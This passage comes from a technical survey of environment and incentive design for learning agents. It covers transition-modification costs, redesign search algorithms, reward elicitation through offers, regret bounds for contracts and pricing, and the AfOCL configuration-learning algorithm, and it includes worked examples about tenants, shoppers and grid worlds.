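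The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. If $p_0$ is the original transition model, $p_u$ the modified one, $\pi$ the agent's current policy, and $q(s,a)$ the long-run share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, the cost is

$$\sum_{s,a} q(s,a) \sum_{s'} p_u(s' \mid s,a) \left[ \log\frac{p_u(s' \mid s,a)}{p_0(s' \mid s,a)} + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s') \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\pi_T(a' \mid s')} \right]$$

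The first logarithm penalizes changes to the environment, and the second penalizes the agent's departure from the target. Suppose the designer changes a transition from 50–50 to 80–20, and the agent takes the target's preferred action 90% of the time instead of 99%. The penalty is 0.19 for the change and 0.14 for the departure. The weights $q(s,a)$ keep the penalty small for changes in states the agent rarely visits.

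This measure has no separate weights like $C_r$ and $C_p$, so a designer can't penalize changes to the environment more heavily. It also rules out making a previously impossible transition possible, because its value for such a change is infinite. For example, a designer could make an existing door stick but couldn't add a new one.

The agent in the experiments learns by policy iteration. In each round it calculates the value of its current policy in the current environment, then shifts towards actions with higher Q-values, choosing each with probability proportional to $\exp(\tau Q)$. A large $\tau$ makes it choose the best action almost every time. The agent assumes the current environment will last. The designer knows how the agent learns and where it starts, so it can plan a whole sequence of changes to minimise the total cost.

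In a 4×4 grid of hilly terrain, the agent received a reward of 1 for any move that ended in the goal cell and −1 for any other. It learned the shortest route in four rounds by itself and in three with the designer's help, which had a total cost of 2.15. Getting it to go around the edge and avoid the centre instead took four rounds and had a cost of 7.17. The final changes roughly amounted to digging a hole in the middle of the grid that the agent would struggle to climb out of. These results show that the method can work, but they come from a tiny grid and an agent whose learning rule the designer knew exactly.

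### A loop that bonuses on states can't produce

Rabinovich and colleagues also give a case where changing the dynamics works and the incentives that researchers were using at the time don't. In a 2×2 grid, the designer wants the agent to keep moving in a circle, but the agent can also stay where it is. Suppose moves always succeed and the designer can add rewards only to states. As in the park example from the previous section, the agent then compares actions only by where they lead. For moving on to be strictly better than staying, each cell must be worth less than the next:

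$$V(1) < V(2) < V(3) < V(4) < V(1)$$

This is impossible, however large the rewards are. Changing the transitions avoids the contradiction because the agent can then end up in a different cell when it tries to stay. In the experiment, the designer induced the circular motion this way.

Transitions are not more powerful than rewards in general. A sufficiently large bonus for each clockwise move would also produce the loop. A designer who can add any reward to any state–action pair can make any policy strictly optimal, whereas changing transitions can't do this if the agent's own rewards are nearly equal. Added rewards lose this advantage when the designer can attach them only to states or has too small a budget. A ban on fines makes the budget matter more, as it did for the parents in the park example. Real designers often face such limits. For example, a shopkeeper can't easily pay customers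 to turn left at the end of an aisle, but can block the way right with a shelf.

### Searching over separate changes

Many real changes are all-or-nothing, such as removing a chair or closing a door, so the designer has to find the best combination. With 40 possible changes, there are 10,701 combinations of at most three, including doing nothing, and 760,099 of at most five. Evaluating each one means solving the agent's problem again, so researchers in automated planning have looked for ways to avoid evaluating most combinations.

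Keren and colleagues (2017), in *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, return to the case of shared interests. In their example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can move the living room furniture or lay high-friction tiles where the robot tends to slip. One of their methods turns the design choices into extra actions that come before the robot's first move, so an ordinary planning program can find the design and the robot's policy together.

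Their other method, Best First Design, searches the combinations using optimistic estimates of their value. Suppose the best design evaluated so far is worth 8, and two unexplored groups of designs have estimated values of 9 and 7. The search explores the first group. If the best design in that group is worth 7.5, the search can stop, because nothing in the second group can be worth more than 7. The result is certain to be optimal if the estimates are never too low. On standard planning problems and the vacuum-cleaner example, the new methods reduced computation by up to 30% compared with an exhaustive search.

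In *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2019) estimate a change's benefit optimistically by evaluating a more generous change. To estimate the benefit of removing one chair, the search calculates the benefit of removing all the furniture in that part of the room, and it can reuse the answer for every other piece there. This saves the most time when that part of the room hardly matters, because one calculation rules out many useless changes.

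The estimates are never too low if no change can hurt the agent and the order of the changes doesn't matter. Both conditions hold when every change gives the agent additional options, since the agent can ignore options it doesn't want. A designer whose interests differ from the agent's can't use this argument, because an option that helps the agent may hurt the designer. For example, a new shortcut to the checkout never makes a customer worse off, but it may reduce the store's sales by taking the customer past fewer shelves.

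Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, let the designer pursue any measurable goal, whether or not the agent shares it. For example, an airport operator might want passengers to pass certain shops on the way to their gates. The designer changes a deterministic environment by removing actions, but must keep every destination reachable.

In the main example, a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a 5×5 grid and is heading for either the top-left or the top-right corner. An observer wants to know which as early as possible. The robot can go straight up for four steps without revealing its destination, because it is still on a shortest route to both corners. If the designer blocks the upward move from the starting cell, the robot has to go left or right immediately, and its first step reveals its destination. The block doesn't lengthen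 the robot's route.

Their algorithm, GER, works as follows:

1. Find the agent's best plans for each possible destination.
2. List the actions the designer could remove. For goals such as early recognition, these are only the actions that appear in the plans from step 1.
3. Try removing one action, then two, and so on, discarding any design that makes a destination unreachable.
4. Keep the design with the best result, choosing the one with the fewest removals if several are equally good.

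GER can stop at any time and return the best design so far. If it has time to try every combination, the result is optimal. The recognition measure is the longest time an agent can follow a shortest route without revealing its destination, so the designer doesn't have to assume the agent will choose the most revealing of several equally short routes. The designer can also allow for a careless agent by including plans up to, say, 50% longer than the shortest.

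Pozanco and colleagues compared GER with an earlier method for making destinations recognisable. On problems that both methods could improve, GER was about 40–110 times faster on average, depending on the type of problem, and its designs were at least as good. In one type of grid problem, it took about 1 second instead of 120, but the earlier method improved only 8 of the 60 problems of that type within the 15-minute limit. GER has more difficulty with goals that involve distance, such as keeping passengers near the shops. The search is larger because GER has to consider removing any action in the environment, and it often needed several minutes to find its best design.

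## Setting incentives while learning what the agent wants

The parents in the park example could calculate the right bonus because they knew what the park and home were worth to their child. Real parents have to work this out from what the child does, and watching the child before offering a bonus isn't enough. If the park and home were both worth ten times as much to the child, the child would behave the same way without a bonus, but the parents would need to offer a bonus ten times larger.

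The parents may not learn enough by asking. Zhang and Parkes point out that an agent may struggle to put a number on each state and has probably never considered most of its possible policies. A designer who can't give the agent orders also can't make it answer questions. Reddi and Brunskill add in *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) that people may be unaware of their own preferences or in denial about them, for example about exercise or healthy food. In both approaches, the designer instead makes offers and learns from the responses.

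### Guess, offer and observe

Zhang and Parkes call their method "active indirect elicitation". In its simplest version, the designer has a fixed target policy and repeats these steps:

1. Guess a reward function that is consistent with everything the agent has done so far, and for which some affordable incentive would make the target policy optimal by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$.
2. Offer the incentive $\Delta$ that would work if the guess were right.
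3. Observe the agent's new policy $\pi$.
4. Stop if $\pi$ is the target. Otherwise, work out what $\pi$ implies about the agent's rewards and return to step 1.

If no guess satisfies step 1, no affordable incentive can induce the target with the required margin.

Step 4 uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. If the agent follows $\pi$ when offered $\Delta$, its own rewards $r_A$ must satisfy

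$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(r_A + \Delta) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The product of the last two factors lists the value of each state to the agent. The inequality means that in every state, the agent's chosen action leads somewhere at least as good as any other action would. It is linear in $r_A$, so each observation cuts the set of possible rewards along flat boundaries.

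The simplest case has one state and two actions. Reddi and Brunskill give the example of a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill and offers money for a lower thermostat setting. Suppose the tenant will accept any weekly payment of at least £5.30, but the landlord knows only that this threshold is between £0 and £16. If the landlord always offers the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves it:

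| Offer | Tenant's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | Accepts | £0–£8 |
| £4 | Refuses | £4–£8 |
| £6 | Accepts | £4–£6 |
| £5 | Refuses | £5–£6 |

Ten offers would narrow the range to less than 2 pence. Zhang and Parkes's method would stop at £8, because it looks for any affordable incentive that works. Making more offers after that makes sense if the landlord expects to pay the same incentive for years.

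### How many rounds the designer needs

With many states, the designer has to find a whole list of rewards. A failed offer rules out the guess behind it, and because the target had a margin of $\varepsilon$, it also rules out every list of rewards close to that guess. Zhang and Parkes show that these nearby lists fill a small box whose sides are proportional to

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

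If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, about $(R_{\max}/\delta)^{|S|}$ boxes cover all the possibilities, so the search ends after a bounded number of rounds no matter how the designer picks its guesses.

That number can be enormous, but the designer can do much better by always guessing the centre of mass of the remaining set. By a theorem of Grünbaum's, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each failed offer therefore removes at least 37% of the possibilities, compared with half in the landlord's one-dimensional problem. The number of rounds is then at most

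$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-1/e} \approx 1.58$$

With 16 states, rewards of at most 4, $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first bound is about $10^{52}$ rounds and the second is 263.

Finding the exact centre of mass is computationally intractable, but the average of a modest number of random points from the set is good enough with high probability. Even this approximation takes about $|S|^6$ steps per round, so Zhang and Parkes also propose a linear program that picks a guess and an incentive together, keeping both the observed behaviour and the target behaviour as far as possible from a tie. The linear program has no logarithmic guarantee but is much faster to compute.

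The search is harder when the designer also has to choose the target. In Zhang and Parkes's version of this problem, the designer records the best result so far and considers only guesses about what the agent wants under which some incentive would beat that result by at least $\kappa$. As in the 2009 procedure for a finite set of candidates, each round either improves the best result or rules out a guess. The final result is within $\kappa$ of the best that any incentive within the budget can achieve with the required margin. Zhang and Parkes proved in 2008 that the number of rounds is bounded, but didn't prove a logarithmic bound for this version.

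In 2009, Zhang and colleagues gave conditions for logarithmic convergence in environment design generally. If the agent has $d$ unknown parameters, each within a range of length $R$, the bound is

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \left\lceil \frac{G_u - G_l}{\kappa} \right\rceil \right\rceil \left( 1 + \left\lceil \log_b \left\lceil \left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d} \right\rceil \right\rceil \right)$$

where $G_u$ and $G_l$ are again the upper and lower bounds on the designer's goal, and $\varepsilon$ now measures how much the parameters can change without changing the agent's decision. With three parameters, $R/\varepsilon = 100$, and goal values between 0 and 16 that the designer wants to get within 1 of the best, this comes to 128 rounds. The most important condition is that the set of remaining parameters must stay convex. If it splits into two separate regions, its centre of mass may lie in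 the gap between them, and ruling out that point may tell the designer nothing. The condition holds when the agent solves a linear program with unknown costs and the designer has a single target decision. The designer also has to accept a slightly lower goal, namely the best one it can reach with twice the usual robustness.

### Experiments with simulated agents

The designer may need far fewer rounds than these bounds suggest. Zhang and Parkes simulated the child's walk home on grids of up to 16 squares, with random rewards for the park and home. They usually set the budget high enough to bring the child home after a visit to the park, but too low to make the child skip the park. Picking guesses and incentives as far as possible from a tie took fewer than 7 rounds on average at every grid size, including the rounds needed to prove that no better incentive existed. Other ways of choosing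 guesses took more rounds, but all averaged under 15 on the larger grids.

They also simulated an advertiser paying a website's publisher to arrange its links as the advertiser wanted. With a fixed target and up to 100 states, the advertiser needed about 10 rounds on average. This is encouraging, but the simulated agents planned perfectly, never changed their preferences, and revealed their complete policy after every offer. Zhang and colleagues' *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* extends the method to designers who observe only part of the agent's behaviour.

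Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of the other assumptions to do little harm, but the basic method treats every answer as conclusive. If the tenant refuses £8 by mistake, the landlord will never consider a threshold below £8 again, and will pay at least that much for something that should cost £5.30. A cautious designer would repeat an offer that got a surprising answer before acting on that answer.

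### Learning rewards by changing the environment

A designer can also learn about an agent's preferences by changing its transitions. Suppose a child can walk to a sweet shop worth $u$ or a toy shop worth $v$, and a reward one step later counts for 0.7 as much. If the toy shop is one step further away than the sweet shop and the child still goes there, then $0.7v \ge u$, so the toy shop must be worth at least 1.43 times as much as the sweet shop. Watching the child repeat the same walk adds no information. If the designer then adds a detour that makes the toy shop two steps further away than the sweet shop, and the child now chooses sweets, then $0.49v \le u$, so the ratio $v/u$ must be between 1.43 and 2.04.

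*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses this idea to learn what a human expert is trying to do. In one example, an expert crosses a maze with three possible goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always heads for the nearest goal, so the learner never learns about the other two. By changing the maze twice, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava.

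Their method keeps a probability for each possible reward function $r$ and chooses the next environment $p$ by solving

$$\max_{p \in P} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\!\left[ V_r^{*,p} - V_r^{\pi,p} \right]$$

where $V_r^{*,p}$ is the best possible return in environment $p$ if the reward function is $r$. The expression measures how much the learner would expect to lose in that environment by acting on its current beliefs instead of the true rewards. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In a corridor where both goals lie in the same direction, the learner loses nothing. At a fork where the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, it loses 0.5 on average, so the fork is the better place to watch the expert. The rule also ignores uncertainty that makes no difference to behaviour in any available environment.

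Like PAIRED's regret score, this gives impossible mazes a score of zero. But a human demonstration is much harder to collect than a simulated episode, so the learner has to choose environments well from the first few rounds. In tests including mazes and simulated robots, choosing the environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and the learned rewards worked better in new environments.

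Changing transitions alone can't show a designer how much to pay an agent that always takes its best action, because multiplying all the agent's rewards by ten wouldn't change what it does in any environment. The designer can learn that the agent values toys between 1.43 and 2.04 times as much as sweets, but has to offer it money at least once to learn what either is worth in pounds. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, because it is likely to make more of them when little is at stake.

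### When bad offers cost money

So far the designer has only counted rounds, but each time the tenant refuses an offer, the landlord also pays for another week of full heating. Suppose that costs £20, the lower setting costs nothing, and the tenant's threshold is either £2 or £10. The landlord can offer £10 every week, or try £2 first and switch to £10 if the tenant refuses. If the two thresholds are equally likely, trying £2 first costs an average of $6H + 5$ pounds over $H$ weeks, compared with $10H$ for offering £10 every week. The low offer is therefore worth trying if at least two weeks remain. If the lower threshold has a probability of only 10%, the landlord should try it only when at least 12 weeks remain.

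Reddi and Brunskill show how to calculate the best sequence of offers when the designer has a probability for each possible threshold. After any series of answers, the landlord needs to remember only the lowest and highest thresholds still possible. With 100 possible thresholds there are at most 5,050 such ranges, so the landlord can treat each range as a state in an ordinary MDP and solve that MDP. The calculation takes about $K^3$ steps for $K$ possible thresholds and an infinite horizon. For more than two actions, Reddi and Brunskill use an approximation and prove a limit on how much the designer can lose by using it.

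Without such probabilities, the designer can look for a method whose regret grows slowly whatever the agent's preferences are.

### Incentives when the designer sees the agent's actions

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among $n$ actions. In each round, the designer offers an incentive for each action, and the agent picks the action for which its own expected reward plus the incentive is highest. The designer sees the choice and receives a random reward of its own, whose average it also has to learn. In one example, a health provider pays patients to take statins. The provider can observe whether a patient takes the pills, but not how much of a burden this is.

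The designer can learn only the differences between the agent's rewards, because adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change any choice. Fortunately, those differences are all it needs in order to set incentives. Dogan and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Offer the maximum incentive for each action in turn, so that the agent tries every action once.
2. In round $t$, offer random incentives with probability $m/t$, where $m$ is a constant of at least 4.
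3. In all other rounds, find rewards for the agent that are consistent with its past choices. Then pick the action that looks best for the designer after payment, and offer the estimated minimum incentive plus a safety payment in case the estimate is too low.

The stated bound on the designer's regret after $T$ rounds is $O(\sqrt{T \log T})$. It requires an agent that knows its own average rewards, has fixed preferences and always responds exactly. The designer must also be able to offer incentives large enough to outweigh any difference between the agent's rewards.

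The stated rate doesn't seem to fit the algorithm, though. With $m = 4$ and four actions, the designer makes about 31 random offers in the first 10,000 rounds and about 49 in the first million. The safety payment depends on the number of random offers, so it falls by only about 16% between those two points. For regret to grow like $\sqrt{T \log T}$, the average loss per round would have to fall about eightfold over the same interval. The average loss should still tend to zero, but much more slowly. The bound's constant is also a problem because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of actions and is at least 512 for 20 actions.

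A rate close to $\sqrt{T}$ is still plausible in this setting because the landlord's halving method works here too. If the agent always responds exactly, 14 offers are enough to find the minimum incentive for one action to within 1/10,000 of its possible range. For four actions, one of which the agent would take anyway, that makes 42 offers. The designer then only has to learn its own average rewards, which is an ordinary bandit problem. The designer can't avoid this part, so the lower bound of about $\sqrt{nT}$ for bandits applies here as well. (A designer that chooses from a short list of configurations can sometimes keep its total regret bounded, because the agent's behaviour reveals more.)

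### Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium from the agent's responses

Sample complexity also depends on whether feedback is exact or noisy. In the first section's leader-follower example, the leader did best by choosing each of its two actions with probability 1/2, because the follower switches to its first action once the leader's first action has a probability above 1/2. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can find this switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the leader then stays just on the side of the switching point that favors it, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ responses, so ten responses are enough to come within 0.001.

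This works because the leader sees exactly what the follower does. In contract design, the designer sees only a random outcome that depends on the agent's hidden action. If a salesperson makes a sale 30% of the time, the designer needs about 2,100 attempts to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, and halving the error takes four times as many.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask how many trials the designer needs in this case in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* A project has $m$ possible outcomes, each worth between 0 and 1 to the designer. In each trial, the designer posts a contract that sets a payment of at most $H$ for each outcome, the agent takes its best action, and the designer sees the outcome. The goal is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best such contract.

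For agents in general, the number of trials must grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, according to a lower bound that Chen and colleagues cite. They avoid this by making two assumptions that are common in economics. The first is that more costly effort never lowers the chance of reaching any given level of success. The second is that effort has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the designer needs at most about

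$$\frac{m^{11} H^{10}}{\varepsilon^{20}}$$

trials, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The method relies on contracts that pay a fixed bonus if the outcome is good enough. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to the designer, and a salesperson whose effort costs $c$ makes a sale with probability $\sqrt{c}$. With a bonus of $r$, the salesperson maximises $r\sqrt{c} - c$, which gives a sale with probability $r/2$. A bonus of 0.4 leads to sales 20% of the time, and a bonus of 0.6 leads to sales 30% of the time. At the effort the salesperson chooses, the bonus equals the extra cost of effort per unit of extra probability. The designer can therefore work out the salesperson's whole cost curve from bonuses and sales figures, without observing effort. In this example the best bonus is 0.5, which leaves the designer an average of 0.125.

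Small errors in the curve could still lead the agent to choose a much worse action than the designer expects. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a small share of the designer's profit to the calculated payments, so that the agent won't switch to an action that is much worse for the designer. If the contract still performs badly in tests, the agent must be using an action missing from the designer's model. The designer adds it and tries again.

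This result shows that the exponential barrier depends on how complicated the agent's options are, but the bound is far too weak for practical use. With two outcomes, $H = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{23}$ trials. Records of which action the agent took are much more informative. With three possible actions and known costs, the corresponding formula gives roughly 200,000 samples.

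### What the contract results mean for regret

If a designer needs about $1/\varepsilon^c$ trials to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best contract, they can keep regret to about $T^{c/(c+1)}$ by alternating between learning and using what they have learned. Chen and colleagues' result has $c = 20$, so regret grows like $T^{20/21}$. Halving the average loss per round then takes about two million times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under square-root regret.

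An earlier algorithm that doesn't need the two assumptions has regret of about $\sqrt{m}\,T^{2m/(2m+1)}$. For ten outcomes, this exponent is also 20/21, so the assumptions improve the guaranteed rate only when there are more than ten outcomes. With fewer, the older guarantee is better. Chen and colleagues also cite an algorithm with regret of $T^{4/5}$ for agents that have only a few actions. Linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value, can be much easier to learn. One algorithm for them has regret of only $\log \log T$ if the designer sees its exact average payoff from each contract it tries.

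### Payments in a Markov decision process

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a designer who offers a payment for each action at each step, where the agent's choice affects both parties' rewards and the next state. In the paper's method, the designer first uses binary search to estimate the price of each action in each state, which is the smallest payment that would induce the agent to take it. The designer then subtracts these prices from its own rewards and runs a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to decide which actions to pay for.

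The agent in this model is still learning, so the designer repeats each offer over many episodes and records how often the agent takes the action. If the agent's regret grows like $T^{\kappa}$ and that of the designer's learning algorithm like $T^{\gamma}$, the total regret is about

$$T^{\alpha} + T^{\gamma} + T^{\kappa}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent $\alpha$ must be larger than $\kappa$ and less than 1, and the agent must visit every state about $T^\alpha$ times in each batch of episodes.

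This regret measures the shortfall in the two parties' combined reward. Payments cancel out of that total, so a designer who pays far too much can still have low regret. The theorem also needs a different definition of the agent's regret. The current one compares the agent with a policy that is optimal for its own rewards alone. An agent that always followed that policy and ignored every payment would meet the condition, but the designer couldn't steer it. The definition should presumably compare the agent with its best response to the payments.

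In Helou's simulation, a fixed subsidy for a less polluting route increased the combined reward and reduced pollution when the agent learned by trial and error. The simulation doesn't test the two-phase method.

### Incentives for continuous choices

Many agents choose an amount, such as how much electricity to use. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study a designer who wants each agent to choose a particular amount and sets a price $p$ per unit for each one. An agent that chooses amount $x$ has a total cost of $\ell(x) + px$, where $\ell$ is a polynomial whose coefficients the designer doesn't know.

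Suppose a household's cost is $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$. Its best response satisfies

$$\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 x + p = 0$$

If the household uses 10 units at a price of 0 and 8 units at a price of 4, then $\theta_1 = -20$ and $\theta_2 = 1$. The designer should set a price of 6 to bring its use down to 7. The designer needs responses to two different prices because a single price gives one equation with two unknowns. An algorithm that always sets the price that is best under its current estimates may therefore stop learning too early.

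With noisy data, two observations aren't enough. Vasileiou and colleagues' algorithm alternates between random prices and prices based on its current estimates, which it updates by least squares. Its regret is $O(T^{\gamma} \log T)$, where the designer can set $\gamma$ to any value from 2/3 up to 1. It can experiment less and less often, unlike earlier methods, which needed continual experimentation to guarantee accurate estimates. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the polynomial's degree, the agent's costs curve upwards by at least a known amount, and the noise in the recorded prices is independent of the agent's choices.

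Regret here is the sum of squared distances from the target, and squaring makes small errors count for less. If the designer's loss is proportional to the unsquared distance, the best guarantee that follows is about $T^{5/6}$. Regret also doesn't include the amount of money paid.

### Which rates are comparable

The table leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

| Setting | What the designer observes | What regret measures | Rate | Main assumption |
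|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives for visible actions | Action and its own reward | Designer's reward after payments | $\sqrt{T \log T}$, as stated | Agent knows its rewards and responds exactly |
| Contracts in general | Outcome | Designer's reward after payments | $T^{2m/(2m+1)}$ | Bounded payments |
| Contracts with few actions | Outcome | Designer's reward after payments | $T^{4/5}$ | Constant number of actions |
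| Contracts with well-behaved effort | Outcome | Designer's reward after payments | $T^{20/21}$ | Costlier effort gives better outcomes, with diminishing returns |
| Payments in an MDP | State and action | Both parties' combined reward | $T^{\max(\alpha,\gamma,\kappa)}$ | Agent learns well and visits every state often |
| Prices for continuous choices | Amount chosen | Squared distance from target | $T^{2/3}$ | Agent's cost is a polynomial of known degree |

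The three contract rates are directly comparable. The first row measures the same kind of loss, so the gap between it and the contract rows roughly indicates how much harder the problem becomes when actions are hidden. The last two rows measure different things, so comparing their exponents with the others isn't a good way to choose between methods. For example, $T^{2/3}$ looks better than $T^{4/5}$, but the guarantee for ordinary distance is $T^{5/6}$, which is slightly worse.

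### Agents that answer with the next offer in mind

All these guarantees except Helou's assume that the agent responds to each offer as if it were the last. A tenant who understands the landlord's method can do better than by answering honestly. Suppose the tenant's threshold is £5.30, but the tenant acts as if it were £12. The tenant refuses £8, accepts £12, then refuses £10 and £11, so the landlord settles on £12 a week instead of £6. The tenant gains £6.70 over the first four weeks, compared with £3.40 for answering honestly, and then £6 a week more than an honest tenant would.

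Dogan and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in their setting. In one example, three actions are worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the designer. Both prefer the second action, so the designer doesn't need to pay anything. But if the agent consistently acts as if the third action were worth 9.5, the designer has to offer about 5.5 for the second. The designer's return falls from 8 to 2.5, and the agent's rises from 4 to 9.5. The designer can't detect this because an agent that really had those preferences would behave the same way.

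Dogan and colleagues argue that most agents don't know enough about the designer's rewards and methods to extract the largest possible payment. That seems reasonable for a patient taking statins, but less so for a large supplier negotiating with a regular customer. The tenant also needed little knowledge to double the landlord's payments.

Zhang and colleagues offer some reassurance for a designer who cares only about getting the target behaviour. A sufficiently patient agent that values the incentives will eventually comply, because otherwise the designer may give up and stop making offers. The landlord would still get the lower thermostat setting, but would pay twice as much for it. The regret bounds don't include this extra payment, because they compare the designer's return with the best return possible given the preferences the agent appears to have.

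## Choosing among configurations when the agent's reward is unknown

Ramponi and colleagues study a designer who doesn't know the agent's reward $r_A$ but can try different configurations and observe the agent's behavior. A shopkeeper who doesn't know what customers want can similarly try different layouts and watch where they go. The designer knows its own reward $r_D$ and the transition models of all $M$ configurations, $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and uses one configuration per episode. The agent plays a best response to that configuration. After each episode, the designer sees which states the agent visited and which actions it took. In a second version of the problem, the designer also gets a noisy measurement of the agent's reward in each state, such as a satisfaction score.

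All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $V_i$ be the designer's expected return from configuration $i$ once the agent has responded, and let $V^*$ be the highest of these. Each use of configuration $i$ adds $\Delta_i = V^* - V_i$ to the designer's regret.

### Treating configurations as slot machines

The simplest approach ignores the agent's behaviour and looks only at the designer's returns. Each configuration is then an option in a multi-armed bandit, and each episode gives one noisy sample of its value. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm named after its "upper confidence bounds", gives configuration $i$ the index

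$$\bar V_i + H\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln k}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar V_i$ is the average return so far, $N_i$ is the number of episodes in which the designer has used the configuration, and $k$ is the current episode. The designer always uses the configuration with the highest index. The second term is large for configurations with few trials, so each of them gets a fair chance.

While a configuration is unused, $N_i$ stays fixed but $\ln k$ keeps rising, so its index eventually exceeds the others and the designer tries it again. Because this retesting never ends, UCB1's regret grows with $\ln K$. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) makes a similar point about more sophisticated bandit methods, which cannot achieve bounded regret if they must keep sampling every option.

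The designer knows much more than an ordinary bandit player, though. Because it knows $p_i$ and $r_D$, it could calculate $V_i$ exactly if it knew the agent's policy, and it learns something about that policy by watching what the agent does in every episode.

### AfOCL: learning from the agent's actions

Ramponi and colleagues' first algorithm is Action-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning, or AfOCL. For each configuration $i$, state $s$ and step $h$, the designer keeps a set $A^i_h(s)$ of plausible actions, meaning those the agent might take there. At the start, every action is plausible everywhere. Each episode then goes as follows:

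1. Calculate an optimistic value for each configuration, assuming that the agent will take whichever plausible action is best for the designer.
2. Calculate each configuration's UCB1 index, and take the smaller of the index and the optimistic value.
3. Use the configuration for which this smaller number is highest.
4. Watch the agent. Wherever it reaches a state at a given step for the first time in this configuration, keep the action it took and discard the rest.

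The optimistic value in step 1 comes from working backwards from the last step, where $\tilde V^i_H(s) = r_D(s)$:

$$\tilde V^i_h(s) = r_D(s) + \max_{a \in A^i_h(s)} \sum_{s'} p_i(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V^i_{h+1}(s')$$

If the optimistic value is too high, using the configuration tends to correct that value, because the agent will eventually do something less favourable than the designer assumed. Otherwise, the designer has found a good configuration.

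Both numbers in step 2 are upper bounds on $V_i$, although the UCB1 index is one only with high probability. Taking the smaller of the two preserves UCB1's regret guarantee and keeps the designer from returning to a configuration just because its index has risen, when its optimistic value is already too low to compete.

### Two layouts worked by hand

Suppose a customer enters a shop and turns left or right, then ends up either in the snack aisle or at the checkout. The owner earns 1 if the customer passes the snacks and 0 otherwise. The customer wants to go straight to the checkout, but the owner doesn't know that. The two layouts lead to the snack aisle with these probabilities:

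| Layout | After a left turn | After a right turn | Optimistic value at the start | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the first episode the owner has no returns to average, so the owner chooses by the optimistic values and uses layout A. The customer turns right. The owner removes "left" from the plausible actions at the entrance in layout A, and the layout's value drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The customer may still have ended up among the snacks by luck, giving the owner a return of 1. That return doesn't affect the calculation, whereas a bandit player would have counted it in favor of layout A.

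In the second episode the owner uses layout B, because its value of 0.6 is higher than layout A's 0.1. The customer turns right again, and layout B's value drops to 0.5. This is still higher than 0.1, so the owner keeps layout B from then on. The total expected regret is 0.4, from the single use of layout A.

With UCB1, the owner would use layout A roughly 310 times in the first 10,000 episodes and 660 times in the first million. The expected regret would be about 124 after 10,000 episodes and 262 after a million.

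### Why one visit can replace many samples

The owner needed only one visit because every customer passes through the entrance. In a larger problem, the agent may rarely reach some states. If it reaches a state in 1% of episodes, the designer will wait 100 episodes on average to see what it does there. But the agent's choice there affects only 1% of episodes, so it can't change the configuration's value by much.

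Ramponi and colleagues' proof relies on this trade-off. Let $S$ be the number of states, and suppose for now that the agent never randomises. The designer will stop using configuration $i$ once it has seen what the agent does in every combination of state and step that the agent reaches with probability at least about $\Delta_i/(2H^2S)$. Each such combination takes at most about $2H^2S/\Delta_i$ uses to appear, on average. There are at most $SH$ combinations, so the designer uses the configuration at most about $2H^3S^2/\Delta_i$ times. Each use loses $\Delta_i$, so the total loss per configuration is at most about $2H^3S^2$, whatever the size of the gap. A bandit player needs about $1/\Delta_i^2$ trials, so its loss is about $1/\Delta_i$, which grows as the gap shrinks.

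The full bound on AfOCL's expected regret, for every $K$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_D(K)] \le O\!\left(\min\left\{ H^2 \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{\ln K}{\Delta_i},\;\; M H^3 S^2 \rho \right\}\right)$$

The first term is UCB1's regret. The second term doesn't depend on $K$, so regret stays bounded. The factor $\rho$ is 1 if the agent never randomises and greater than 1 if it does.

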